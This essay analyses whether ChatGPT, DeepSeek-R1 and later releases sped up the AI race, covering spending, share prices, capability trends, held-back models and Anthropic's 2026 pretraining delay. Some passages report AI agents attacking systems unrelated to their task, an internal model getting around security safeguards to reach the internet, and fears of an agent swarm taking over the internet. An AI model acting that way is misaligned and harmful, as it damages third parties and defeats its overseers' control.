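$79 million × 3.5³ ≈ $3.4 billion

Few companies would spend that much on one model without expecting a large market for it. ChatGPT showed that such a market existed, which may have kept the growth of training compute from slowing. That would still count as lasting acceleration, because subsequent models would have arrived later without ChatGPT. Epoch AI writes that growing revenue and funding have let OpenAI and Anthropic add computing power faster than the world as a whole, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is hard to test because nobody knows when the growth would have slowed or how soon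 another chatbot would have revealed the same market.

### A statistical test around ChatGPT's launch

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, formally tested for a sudden change. They combined two monthly US series from January 2014 to December 2023. The first counts newly published patents and patent applications in eight areas of AI, using a dataset in which the US patent office identifies AI inventions with machine learning. The dataset covers 7.1 million documents from those ten years. The second series summarises Google searches for 20 terms, including "machine learning", "AI regulation" and "ChatGPT". Their model predicts the number of patents and the level of public interest, and allows each to affect the other.

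They then tested every month of 2022 as a possible turning point. For each month, they fitted the model to the 12 months before it, to the 12 months after it, and to the whole period. If the relationship changed in that month, the two half-period models should predict better than the single one. A score combines the improvements for patents and searches, and a negative score means that splitting the period made the predictions worse overall.

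Four of the 12 months contained a well-known event: the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and ChatGPT. The other eight served as placebos, months in which the test should find nothing unusual. February, a placebo month, had the best score, 0.358. ChatGPT's month scored −3.71 and came 11th. The event months averaged −2.09, barely above the placebos' −2.26. Rafe and Das state that no event month was in the top three, but DALL-E 2's month is second in their table. This error doesn't affect the result for ChatGPT. They also found that the estimated links between patents and searches shifted most around ChatGPT's launch, but the score doesn't include this shift.

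The test provides almost no evidence about the pace of frontier developers. The American patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the inventor files it, so an application filed the day after ChatGPT's launch would have appeared around June 2024, five months after the data end. Nearly all the patent documents in the "after" period therefore describe work from before the launch. More recent patents would also be a poor guide, because they do not record how soon a company trains its next model. Google searches measure public attention, which certainly rose after ChatGPT but need not have changed anyone's research. The low rank of ChatGPT's month is weak evidence against a sudden acceleration, and a top rank would have been equally weak evidence for one.

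### What investors made of R1

ChatGPT gave investors a reason to expect more spending on chips, but after R1 many of them expected less. Taboga measures how far share prices fell between the close of trading on Friday 24 January 2025 and the close on Monday 27 January, and compares the fall with the reaction to Kimi K3, a much larger model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026.

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
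|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times. After R1, the losses were concentrated among companies that supply computing power, while after Kimi K3 the largest losses in Taboga's data were at other Chinese AI developers. Taboga attributes the difference to what investors inferred from each model. R1 came with reports of very low costs, which suggested that the industry might need fewer chips than investors had assumed. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, so investors mainly learned that there was one more strong supplier.

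Taboga offers this as an interpretation and doesn't claim that either release caused the falls. Both periods coincided with company earnings reports. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. These events could have deepened the falls or partly offset them, so the figures aren't even an upper limit on the releases' effect. R1 had also been public for four days when its window opened. Taboga chose that window because market commentary placed the reaction there, and choosing days on which prices moved makes a reaction easier to find.

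These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but DeepSeek probably still had a lot to do with Nvidia's fall. Nvidia's shares lost 17.0% in one trading day while the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, so the news that day must have concerned chips far more than the economy in general. Market commentators at the time blamed DeepSeek's claims about cheap training. But a fall in a share price reflects what investors expect, and it affects the pace of AI development only if companies then change what they spend.

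### What companies spent after R1

Companies kept increasing their spending. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced plans in early 2025 to spend far more on data centres that year than in 2024. The hyperscalers' capital spending rose by 73% in 2025, faster than the year before, according to Vanguard. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later, according to Taboga.

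People also used far more AI. Taboga estimates weekly use on OpenRouter, a model marketplace. Taboga's figures for American developers cover the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, tokens | Four American developers, tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
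| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares seem to have asked how many chips the industry would need for the amount of AI use they already expected. The total depends on two things:

chips needed = amount of use × chips needed for each unit of use

If a new method makes models ten times cheaper to run and use stays the same, demand for chips falls by 90%. If use grows 14-fold, as it did on OpenRouter in the year after R1, demand rises by 40%. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when people use more of a resource in total because they can use it more efficiently. Developers can also use what they save on training to build better models, as Amodei predicted. Reasoning models and agents pushed demand up further because they need many more tokens for each task.

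The later figures show that the feared fall in demand for chips didn't happen, but they don't show that R1 raised demand. Nvidia's revenue might have grown faster if nobody had published R1's methods. A share price can fall on news that really does reduce future growth, even if revenue still rises from one year to the next, because investors compare a company's prospects with what they expected the day before. Epoch AI's chip series shows no obvious effect in either direction. Epoch fits a single growth rate of 2.5-fold a year to the whole period since 2024, which includes a year before R1.

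OpenRouter's figures are also a poor measure of R1's influence. The marketplace handles only part of the world's AI use, and it may have grown partly by attracting customers who used to buy directly from developers. Most of the increase came a year or more after R1, in the first half of 2026, when use rose almost eightfold. The American developers' share hardly changed in the first year and then fell steeply. If R1 alone had drawn customers away from them, the fall should have started sooner. Newer and stronger open models are a more likely cause.

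### When capabilities began to improve faster

Spending matters to the race because it should eventually produce more capable models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. In December 2025, Epoch AI analysed 149 models from the previous four years and found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR measures how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. On that measure, progress sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

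The 90% range for the turning point in the index, 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, includes neither launch. It begins more than three months after ChatGPT's release and ends five months before R1's. Epoch AI warns that the scores for models from before 2023 are uncertain, which makes the rate before the turning point less reliable.

The arrival of reasoning models fits the evidence better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight ways of describing progress on four measures and judged each by how well it predicted later results. Three of the measures showed an acceleration: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best description used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that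 gives models only five attempts, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before reasoning models.

The speed-up may be mostly in mathematics and programming. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on these subjects, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The index's scale also depends partly on its statistical model. The forum post *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. A doubling in points gained per year is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't mean that capability in general grew twice as fast.

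R1 came too late to start this acceleration, and it was not the strongest reasoning model at its release. Epoch AI currently scores it at 139.7, below the 142.7 of o1, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. METR estimated time horizons of 27 minutes for R1 and 39 minutes for o1, though with wide margins of error. R1 could have sped up the frontier only by changing what other developers did next. If it did, the line for reasoning models should have become steeper during 2025.

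Technical progress does not seem to have sped up after R1. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line of 14 points a year to the scores of record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. Extended to mid-September 2026, the line reaches about 166, the score OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But only two of the models used to fit the line, o1-mini and o1, came out before R1, so the data can rule out a dramatic change after R1 but not a small one.

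ChatGPT is harder to rule out as a cause of faster progress, because a company that raised its budget in early 2023 would have had a better model as a result only a year or more later. Epoch AI's scores for models without reasoning fit such a delay. The best score was 126.2 when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had raised it by only 0.3 points by the end of February 2024. Over the next twelve months it rose by 11.1 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. Reasoning models can't explain this acceleration, since the series leaves them out.

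Competition for the lead also became closer at that point. The Decoder reports that GPT-4 had led the index for about a year, and that after Claude 3 Opus overtook it, the lead changed hands 17 times and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. More companies could now build a leading model, as one would expect if ChatGPT had led them to invest.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time. The following year would then look slow and the year after that fast, even if rivals had improved at a constant rate. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from 120.8 to 130.1. At the bottom of that range, the gain in the first year would be 5.7 points instead of 0.3, and much of the bend would disappear.

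ChatGPT may also have helped pay for the research behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1, because its subscribers brought in revenue and gave investors a reason to fund the company. If so, ChatGPT contributed to part of the acceleration that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. OpenAI has not published the research budgets needed to tell whether o1 would have arrived as early without that money.

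## Other launches, and launches held back

Trends in spending and capability can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of Bing and GPT-4, which followed within four months. Other releases, and models that developers held back, offer a different kind of evidence. If a strong release makes rivals hurry, strong releases besides ChatGPT and R1 should have drawn similar reactions, and rivals should move more slowly when a developer holds a model back, or at least no faster than they would have otherwise.

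The comparison is rough because the competitors, and the models they had nearly ready, were different at each release. Launches that drew no reaction are also evidence, so the cases below include a strong model that caused no known alarm and two occasions when Anthropic chose to wait.

### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's second "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, the phrase reporters had used about Google three years earlier. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, notes that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October. ChatGPT still had more, with 800 million weekly users, but OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and could not risk looking like the loser.

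Altman wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents* summarizes the report by The Wall Street Journal, which saw the memo. Staff were to make the chatbot faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. To free people for this work, Altman postponed advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

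This is stronger evidence of a changed plan than we have for Google's alarm in 2022. Pichai denied issuing a code red, whereas Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, discussed OpenAI's code red with reporters and confirmed that ChatGPT had received more resources. But everything on Altman's list concerned a product that people were already using. The memo is not known to have led OpenAI to start or enlarge a training run, and it delayed a source of revenue that could have paid for chips. OpenAI may have sped up improvements to ChatGPT while slowing down nearly all its other work.

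OpenAI was also worried about ChatGPT before Google released Gemini 3. The company grades its internal alarms yellow, orange or red, and it had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Users had complained that GPT-5, launched in August, felt cold and was less helpful with simple questions. Google's release probably made an existing effort more urgent.

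### Whether GPT-5.2 was already due

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, ten days after the memo and 23 days after Gemini 3. Its release dates seem to support the idea of a hurried reply. By 9to5Mac's dates, GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1.

However, OpenAI had almost certainly finished the model before the code red. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that business customers had been testing it for "several weeks". If "several" means at least three, they had it by 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 came out. The model's training text ran to 31 August, according to *GPT-5.2* (Willison, 2025). That date fits a model built during the autumn, but it is weaker evidence than the customer tests, since a developer can train on text that is already months old. Simo also told Axios that OpenAI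 works on several models at once (*OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025), which makes the short interval after GPT-5.1 less surprising.

The Verge's Tom Warren reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up to the 9th under pressure from competitors (quoted in Okemwa, *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*). Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. According to VentureBeat, Max Schwarzer, who led the final stages of training, also told reporters that OpenAI had been planning the release for a long time.

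These accounts are largely compatible, because OpenAI could have planned the release for months and still changed the week at the end. If Warren's sources were right, the original date was 31 December at the latest, so OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward by at most 20 days in response to Gemini 3. R1 may have led to a similar change in o3-mini's release date, of about a week.

There is little sign that OpenAI dropped safety checks to gain those days. Simo denied that the company had rushed the release. In the same week, OpenAI postponed its "adult mode" from December to the first quarter of 2026 while it worked on distinguishing teenagers from adults, even though launching on time might have helped it keep users. The alarm was also brief. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and that he expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's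 *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

### The replies to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, and K3 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first. Google also released new models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was unusually fast and efficient for its ability.

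According to Taboga, some commentators take this sequence to suggest that American developers keep a reserve of trained models and release one whenever a competitor catches up. Taboga finds the sequence consistent with such a strategy but adds that no public evidence confirms it.

Developers do have finished models that the public can't use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release generally. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that some customers had limited access.

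But Anthropic said it held Mythos Preview back because the model was so good at hacking that defenders needed to use it first, before other developers had anything like it. GPT-4 spent much of the seven months before its release in testing. A developer can also delay a model because it lacks the chips to serve millions of people. To confirm the reserve hypothesis, someone would have to show that a developer had a model that had passed its tests, could have served it, and waited for a rival to move. A launch plan or an internal message could show that, but no such evidence has become public.

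Coincidence explains more than one might expect. Suppose that four American developers each launch an important model every 60 days, on dates that have nothing to do with one another. The chance that at least one of them launches within ten days of any given event is

1 − (50 ÷ 60)⁴ ≈ 52%

The chance of two or more launches by coincidence is about 13%. These launch rates are invented but plausible for 2026. One new model soon after K3 would therefore be almost no evidence of a reaction, and two would be only somewhat stronger evidence.

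If the new models were responses to K3, they came so quickly that K3 can have affected only late decisions, such as the launch date, the price or whether to cut the last tests short. A developer needs months to prepare, train and test a frontier model. "We don't turn around these models in just a week," Simo said of GPT-5.2. The same is true of the quick responses in the earlier episodes.

| Release | Rival's next model | Days between them | Sign that the rival already had the model |
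|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Google's Bard | 111 | Google was already testing LaMDA, on which Bard ran |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's o3-mini | 11 | OpenAI had previewed it a month earlier |
| Gemini 3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 | Customers had tested it for several weeks |
| Kimi K3 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | A few | The interval is too short for training |

The most visible reactions are thus the weakest evidence about the pace of research. If K3 led a developer to order more chips or start a larger training run, the resulting model might not appear until 2027, when few people would connect it with K3.

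A real reserve of finished models would also change the argument about races. A competitor's release would determine when customers got a model, but the developer would have built it on its own schedule. This may be harmless for the pace of research, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hidden lead that a developer builds up this way can make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

Rivals also had less reason to panic over K3 than its score suggests. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity and the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers, which limited how many customers it could take from rivals. Investors lowered their valuations of other Chinese developers much more than those of American ones.

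### A strong model that caused no alarm

Before K3, the best open-weight model on the same index was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. It scored about five points below the best closed model. In some ways it resembled R1 more than K3 did, since R1 had upset the industry in January 2025 as a cheap, open Chinese model close to the frontier. Running all the tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2 and $2,437 with K3, and GLM-5.2 produced text more than five times as fast.

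No developer is known to have declared an emergency, formed a war room or moved a launch because of GLM-5.2. The closest thing to a reaction was OpenAI's July 2026 price cut on its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, but GLM-5.2 was only one of many cheap Chinese models that may have contributed to it.

The most likely explanation is that rival leaders learned little from GLM-5.2. By mid-2026 they had seen a long series of strong open models from China and expected the next one to be better. R1 had surprised them with both its low cost and how close it came to o1. If rivals react to surprise, then the size of their reaction depends more on how far a model departs from expectations than on how good it is, and each release reduces the reaction to the next one like it.

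The difference between the apparent reactions to K3 and GLM-5.2 may mostly reflect how much attention each model received. Journalists look for competitors' responses after a famous release but not after an obscure one. The only evidence that anyone changed plans because of K3 is the dates, and a search would probably find similar dates for GLM-5.2.

### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, at least six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. To avoid speeding up progress, the company generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, and it meant to be careful about demonstrating new abilities. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public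 models had narrowed.

Later that year, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) held this decision up as a model in a paper called *Decoding Intentions*. The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. Anyone can claim to be cautious, so a claim becomes believable only when it costs something. CSET distinguishes four ways to pay:

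- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment and would lose face by breaking it.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender keeps paying as time goes on.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back later.

The paper classes Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic kept giving up revenue it could not recover. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, it says that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The paper is more critical of OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT's launch overshadowed the detailed safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 a few months later. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

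Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude did not stop the event it was meant to avoid, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. The delay was also a poor signal to rivals, because Anthropic did not explain it publicly until 8 March 2023, 98 days after ChatGPT's release. It could not reassure competitors that had never heard of Claude, and it might have made those that had more nervous, since Anthropic could release the chatbot any day. According to Roose's sources, OpenAI hurried because it feared being upstaged.

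An email from that autumn makes their account more believable. On 1 October 2022, Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company soon release a small open language model, about as capable as GPT-3, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. Willison (2026) quotes the email, which came to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It concerns a different product, but it shows that OpenAI's chief executive was thinking about getting ahead of competitors two months before ChatGPT's release.

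Altman's reasoning also contradicts the usual claim that a launch speeds up competitors. He thought such a release would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to find funding. By that reasoning, holding back leaves competitors more room. OpenAI did not release an open language model of that kind until 2025, so nobody knows whether the plan would have worked. ChatGPT did not discourage Google, although it may have discouraged small companies whose projects never became public.

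If Anthropic could have released Claude to the public on 1 July 2022, and the public and Google had reacted as they later did to ChatGPT, the rush would have begun 152 days earlier. On those assumptions, Anthropic's restraint delayed it by about five months. The true delay was probably shorter, and may have been zero, because Anthropic was a young company with few chips and Meta's BlenderBot had shown that a public chatbot could easily fail.

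There is also no sign that a competitor slowed down in return. Under Gan's model, one developer's restraint would slow the others only partially, and only if they noticed it. The clearest benefit was the safety research that Anthropic did on Claude in the meantime, which did not depend on OpenAI's decisions.

Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes the accusation that the company's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy. Anthropic's statement of March 2023 committed the company only to being "thoughtful" about demonstrations. But a reader of CSET's paper could easily have taken the delay, which lasted less than a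 year, for a lasting norm.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

By 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front of the AI race, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for a slower one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons that September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the incident at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

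His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and it committed to this whatever others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The last step was to try to coordinate with China.

Amodei also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By that standard, any months Anthropic gained in 2022 were worth far less than the same number of months would be now.

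On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights before it began. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January.

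The delay covers pretraining, while Anthropic's other research continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the programs that detect misuse, which had delayed some launches. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

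Anthropic's strategy is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company makes others copy its precautions. For example, he tells new recruits to let the employers they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those employers then take an interest in the practice. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, but he acknowledges, as executives in this industry seldom do in writing, that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

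This is a more general version of the claim about ChatGPT and R1. It deserves some weight because it embarrasses the person making it, and because he has watched competitors react to his company's models for years. But it is still an opinion about the direction of the effect, and he does not estimate the effect's size or name a release that caused it.

### What six weeks are worth

Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Earlier trends give a rough idea of what a competitor could do in that time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 5^(42 ÷ 365), or about 1.2, in six weeks. The best reasoning models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is about 1.6 points in six weeks. The gain would be larger if progress has sped up since the summer, as Amodei believes.

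Anthropic may lose less than that, because it can use the chips reserved for pretraining to improve the models it already has. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a "natural cycle" presented as a pause, in which Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Neither commenter had evidence. Even if the delay is genuine, it is the opposite of a pull-forward. The public will get one model six weeks later than planned, unless every later model is also late.

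Under CSET's test, a signal is convincing only if the sender gives something up, so it matters what Anthropic loses by delaying. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. That seems to count against calling the delay a sacrifice, but investors may have been buying for another reason, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The public promise also commits Anthropic to some degree, because starting early would now be embarrassing.

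### How others responded

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay of their own on the same day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits, to be revised over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A company gives up little by agreeing that everyone should slow down until it has to go first, and the article mentions no new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

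OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, before Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic's November delay cannot have caused OpenAI's. OpenAI acted after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had also paused some training by the start of September. Both companies were responding to alarming behaviour by AI agents, so delays at different developers can share a cause, just as launches can. OpenAI's slowdown may still have made Anthropic's easier. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post observed that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, which would leave Anthropic no further behind.

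Google gave no sign of slowing. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities. DeepMind could not have been responding to the essay, but Amodei wants the law to slow down self-improvement.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's motive. Writing about the September essay before the delay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says he believes Amodei's concern is sincere. But he argues that it comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions, since every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic and the company went ahead with selling shares to the public. If the delay turns out to be costly for Anthropic, it will answer this objection better than an essay does.

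In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that if Anthropic races to the front to raise standards, it leads others to race too, and that the standards it is raising are far too low to justify this. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can raise standards from second place, though less strongly. Amodei thus accepts that leading accelerates the field and that following still does some good. Anyone who agrees with both points needs to know which effect is larger before concluding that Anthropic should lead. Amodei says the company's record supports his choice, but a record of good practices can't show how much slower the field would have moved behind a different leader.

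Less than a week after the announcement, nobody can tell whether the delay will change what competitors do. Anthropic has not yet reached the month when it plans to start training, and it may extend the delay. Rivals could copy the delay, ignore it or use the six weeks to get ahead, and any effect on their models would take months to appear. The clearest sign that the delay had influenced a competitor would be if that company postponed a training run without having had a security incident of its own.

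## How large the speed-up was, and whether others would have done the same

Anthropic announced how long its pretraining delay would last, but we can only estimate how much time ChatGPT's early launch saved. The published figures are guesses, mostly from forum comments posted in 2023 by people who follow AI closely. They range from a few days to several years, partly because some estimate the effect of one researcher's work or a single launch, while others estimate the effect of a whole company's existence.

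### One to four weeks, or eight to sixteen

The most detailed exchange took place under Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). In it, he defended his early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human rankings that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Christiano had led a team working on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021. In a footnote, he guessed that his work there had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

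Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought Christiano was greatly underrating RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have found this out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long.

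Habryka then explained his figure. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what large companies spent internally. On that base, the extra money comes to

$10 billion ÷ $500 billion = 2%, or $10 billion ÷ $200 billion = 5%

Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. He guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) one to two weeks sooner, or less than a week sooner if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

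Habryka estimated a speed-up of 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, so he thought it would count for three to five times as much as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka went higher because he thought the extra investment would attract more, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. Both men suspected that the number of new competitors mattered more than the size of the speed-up.

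Some of Habryka's premises now look wrong. Microsoft was already working on its chatbot in the summer of 2022, so ChatGPT can't have started Microsoft's side of the race. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading that it had 100 million monthly users, a figure that was probably about three times too high.

### Turning money into time

The same $10 billion can represent very different amounts of time. If investment is growing steadily, a permanent increase puts it ahead of its old schedule by

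time gained (in years) = ln(1 + extra share) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

The table uses two growth rates for the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, 28% a year before ChatGPT and 70% a year after GPT-4.

| Total AI investment | Share added by $10 billion | Time gained at 28% growth | Time gained at 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 2% | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| $200 billion | 5% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
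| $100 billion | 10% | 20 weeks | 9 weeks |
| $50 billion | 20% | 39 weeks | 18 weeks |

These figures show how much sooner investment happens. AI progress should be brought forward by less, because it also depends on skilled people and new ideas, and each extra dollar buys less. Christiano's figure of one to two weeks is a little under half the time in the top two rows at 70% growth, which seems a reasonable discount.

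The lower rows matter because Habryka's total was probably too high. Another commenter calculated that if four large companies each spent $50 billion on AI, each could employ about 55,000 people at $300,000 a year and spend twice that payroll on equipment. He thought $50 billion for the large companies together was more realistic. The largest cloud companies' capital spending for all purposes was $154 billion in 2023, which partly supports his doubt, although that figure leaves out salaries. With a smaller total, the same $10 billion represents more time, which helps Habryka's case.

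The faster growth in spending since then supports Christiano's argument that the dollar amount is little guide to the speed-up unless we know how soon companies would have spent the money anyway. If ChatGPT's launch brought the whole surge in capital spending forward by one month, it added about $9 billion in 2024, almost $20 billion in 2025 and almost $40 billion in 2026. A launch can therefore account for far more than $10 billion in spending and still have moved AI forward by only a few weeks.

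### Larger estimates for larger causes

About seven months after ChatGPT's launch, a participant in another forum discussion guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months. He reasoned that OpenAI had almost no other serious competitor in released products, and that the company had probably launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. Roose's sources said OpenAI feared a rival would launch first, but that rival could as easily have been Google.

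The size of the estimate is harder to defend. If OpenAI had waited to launch its chatbot until it released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the chatbot would have come out 104 days later, or about three and a half months. ChatGPT's launch could account for a speed-up of three to five months only if nearly every week it was early brought powerful AI forward by a week. GPT-4 would have to account for the rest, and OpenAI had held that model for about seven months before releasing it.

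Another commenter guessed that something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later if OpenAI had not scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and invested in RLHF. He called this "eyeballing" and asked for better-informed estimates. His guess is about the effect of several years of OpenAI's research, not its choice of launch date, so it can be correct even if the launch itself saved only weeks.

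| Cause | Estimated time saved | What arrived sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | A few days | Powerful AI |
| ChatGPT's release, according to Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | AGI |
| ChatGPT's release, according to Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | AGI |
| Anthropic's existence | 3 to 5 months | Powerful AI |
| OpenAI's investment in GPT-3 and RLHF | 3 to 7 years | A product like ChatGPT |

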